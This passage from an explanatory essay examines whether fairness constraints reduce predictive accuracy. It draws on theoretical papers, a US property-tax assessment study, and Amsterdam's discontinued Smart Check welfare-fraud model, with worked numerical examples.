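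The requirement about B's size is less strict. In the example, the method works until B makes up 62.5% of applicants. Above that share, constrained training rejects everyone. If B makes up no more than a quarter of the data and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the method works no matter how severe the two kinds of bias are, as long as the records still show some of B's successes.

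Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax the assumption about random mistakes by letting the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit that is less than one half. They also prove that, in the original setting, Blum and Stangl's conditions on group size and bias are necessary as well as sufficient. For arbitrary data, they obtain a similar result if the model can decline to judge doubtful cases. For arbitrary types of model, they assume the best one is robust, meaning that small distortions of the data would not change which model is best.

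All these extensions still assume that the best model satisfies equal opportunity on correct data. Sharma and Deshpande also find that recovery can become impossible when the same bias distorts the data repeatedly.

### Do these results assume their conclusion?

As in the earlier hiring example, the same files could have come from managers who made no mistakes. The fairness constraint would then reduce accuracy from 80% to 75.5%. Critics can therefore argue that fairness improves accuracy only because the researchers assumed that the true outcomes were fair.

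Wick, Panda and Tristan assume in *Unlocking Fairness* that the true labels are fair. They answer the objection that this makes every fair model accurate by pointing out that a model that guesses at random is also fair. Under their assumption, a fairness constraint could improve accuracy, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

The researchers therefore created datasets in which they knew the correct outcomes. Some were entirely artificial, while others used the COMPAS data, with rearrests treated as correct and artificial bias added. In the main tests, the two groups had equal base rates. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one when measured against the biased outcomes, but they were more accurate when measured against the correct outcomes, and their lead grew as the researchers added bias.

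Wick and colleagues also tested COMPAS data in which the base rates differed. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy when they had added little bias to the data and improved it when they had added a lot. To see why this might happen, suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. Treating the groups as equal overstates B's rate by ten percentage points, which is worse than trusting records that understate it by five points but better than trusting records that understate it by 20. So a constraint can help even when the groups are not exactly equal, but the developer has to know roughly which error is larger.

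One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also objected that all its experiments used synthetic data, and that its new training method assumed access to unlabelled data that were already fair. The objection about synthetic data largely holds, because although the COMPAS tests used real people's records, the bias was artificial. The experiments show what a given amount of bias would do, but they don't measure how much bias real records contain.

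Another reviewer suspected that the paper's target was a straw man. The reviewer thought that most researchers already knew that a trade-off measured on biased data reveals little about true accuracy, and that several had said so. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer accepted that the field might be more confused about this than they had thought.

The circularity is clearer in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019). They assume that the recorded outcomes are correct but the inputs are noisier for one group, which makes its qualified and unqualified members harder to tell apart. They measure how easily the two can be told apart, which they call "separability", with Chernoff information, a quantity from information theory that indicates how low the best classifier's error can be.

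Suppose an employer uses a test to hire from two groups, A and B, and half of each group is qualified. Within each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified people follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 10. Unqualified people average 40 in both groups, while qualified people average 70 in A and 60 in B. The cut-offs that produce the fewest errors are 55 for A, with 6.7% errors, and 50 for B, with 15.9%. The employer can lower B's cut-off to 45 so that it rejects the same share of qualified people in both groups. It then wrongly accepts 31% of B's unqualified members, and B's overall error rate rises to 18.8%. An employer that has only these test scores cannot equalize the two groups' rejection rates for qualified people without making more errors overall.

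Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always "ideal" data for which the fair model is also the most accurate. In the example, B's unqualified members could average 30 in such data. The best cut-off for B would then be 45, and the error rate would be 6.7% in both groups. But the theorem shows only that such data are mathematically possible. It is no evidence that B's unqualified members would average 30 on a better test.

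Their advice to collect more inputs is more useful because it doesn't require ideal data. If everyone in B took a second, equally good test with independent errors, and the employer averaged the two scores, B's error rate would fall from 15.9% to 7.9%, which would improve both accuracy and fairness.

The theorems and simulations show that a fairness constraint does not always reduce accuracy on the target. But justifying a constraint for a particular dataset requires evidence from outside the records, such as a sample of correct outcomes. Blum and Stangl point to offences that are about equally common in different groups but lead to very different arrest rates.

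### Property taxes: better data improve both

Most American homeowners pay a property tax in proportion to the value of their home. A local assessor estimates that value, usually from basic facts such as size and age. Buyers and sellers know much more, because they can walk through the house.

Suppose two houses look alike in the assessor's files, but one would sell for $100,000 and the other for $300,000. The assessor values both at $200,000. With a tax rate of 1%, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper home's value but only 0.67% of the more expensive one's. If the assessor learns more about the houses and changes the estimates to $140,000 and $260,000, the owners pay 1.4% and 0.87% of their homes' values. The new estimates are more accurate and also make the tax fairer.

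*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied this pattern in 26 million home sales between 2018 and 2023, from 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. It measured accuracy by the average percentage gap between assessed value and sale price, and unfairness by regressivity, the tendency to assess cheaper homes at a higher share of their price than more expensive ones. Assessments were regressive in 98% of counties, and counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones.

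The researchers then ran two experiments, training a separate model for each county and testing it on the latest year of sales. In the first, they compared a model that used three facts about each property with one that used up to 12 more. In the second, they started with the county's existing assessments and added census data about the neighbourhood, such as income, education and age, but not race. They left out states that cap increases in assessments. The table counts the counties where both accuracy and fairness changed by a statistically significant amount:

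| | More property details | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant changes in both | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other worsened | 1 | 9 |

The census data tended to lower assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, and to raise them elsewhere. But in both experiments, most counties did not change significantly on both measures, so the near-perfect success rates apply to a minority of the places tested.

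A more accurate model can still be less fair. Smith and colleagues show that if two models have the same average estimate, the more accurate one can be more regressive only if its estimates vary less from house to house. But extra inputs usually make estimates vary more.

Property tax appeals can make assessments more accurate overall but less fair. Suppose an assessor values two $500,000 homes at $600,000 and $400,000, and a $100,000 home at $120,000. If only the owner of the home assessed at $600,000 appeals, and the assessment is corrected to $500,000, the assessments become more accurate overall. But the expensive homes are now assessed at an average of 90% of their value, down from 100%, while the cheap home stays at 120%. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023.

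This is the strongest real-world evidence against a general trade-off, but it does not test fairness constraints, because the researchers improved the inputs and imposed no rule about equal outcomes. Their definition of fairness also makes a trade-off less likely, since a model that predicted every sale price perfectly would be perfectly fair. There was also plenty of room for improvement, since only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used automated valuation models. A county that already had excellent models might face a trade-off.

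The study also treats sale prices as true values. Smith and colleagues cite research in which appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. If sale prices contain the same bias, they understate what the homes would be worth without discrimination. Even so, moving assessments closer to sale prices would reduce the excess tax that many owners in these neighbourhoods pay.

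### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to correct bias in a model called Smart Check, which was meant to select welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications. An investigation can delay payments, and officials may demand bank statements or visit people's homes.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The recorded outcome was whether an application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted involved subjective judgement.

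Journalists later analysed the results with the city's help. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
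| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. By the measure in the last row, however, it was biased against Dutch applicants.

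To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. In tests, this almost closed the gap the city had targeted. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city had not tried to correct.

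The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. An employee checked the applications it flagged, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding faulty applications. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot, saying it would have been hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm.

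The pilot does not show that making the model fairer made it less accurate. Lighthouse Reports found it hard to tell why performance dropped. One likely cause is that the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants, since more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the reversed bias, which the low cut-off does not obviously explain.

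Wick and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in a simulation. When the training data were an unrepresentative sample, two methods that enforced fairness on those data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, where the people investigated in the past did not represent new applicants well. The city had also based its correction on the bias it measured in one set of applications, and that correction may not have suited the next set.

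Some critics would have opposed even an accurate and unbiased model. A council representing welfare recipients called the experiment disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After spending roughly €500,000, the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.
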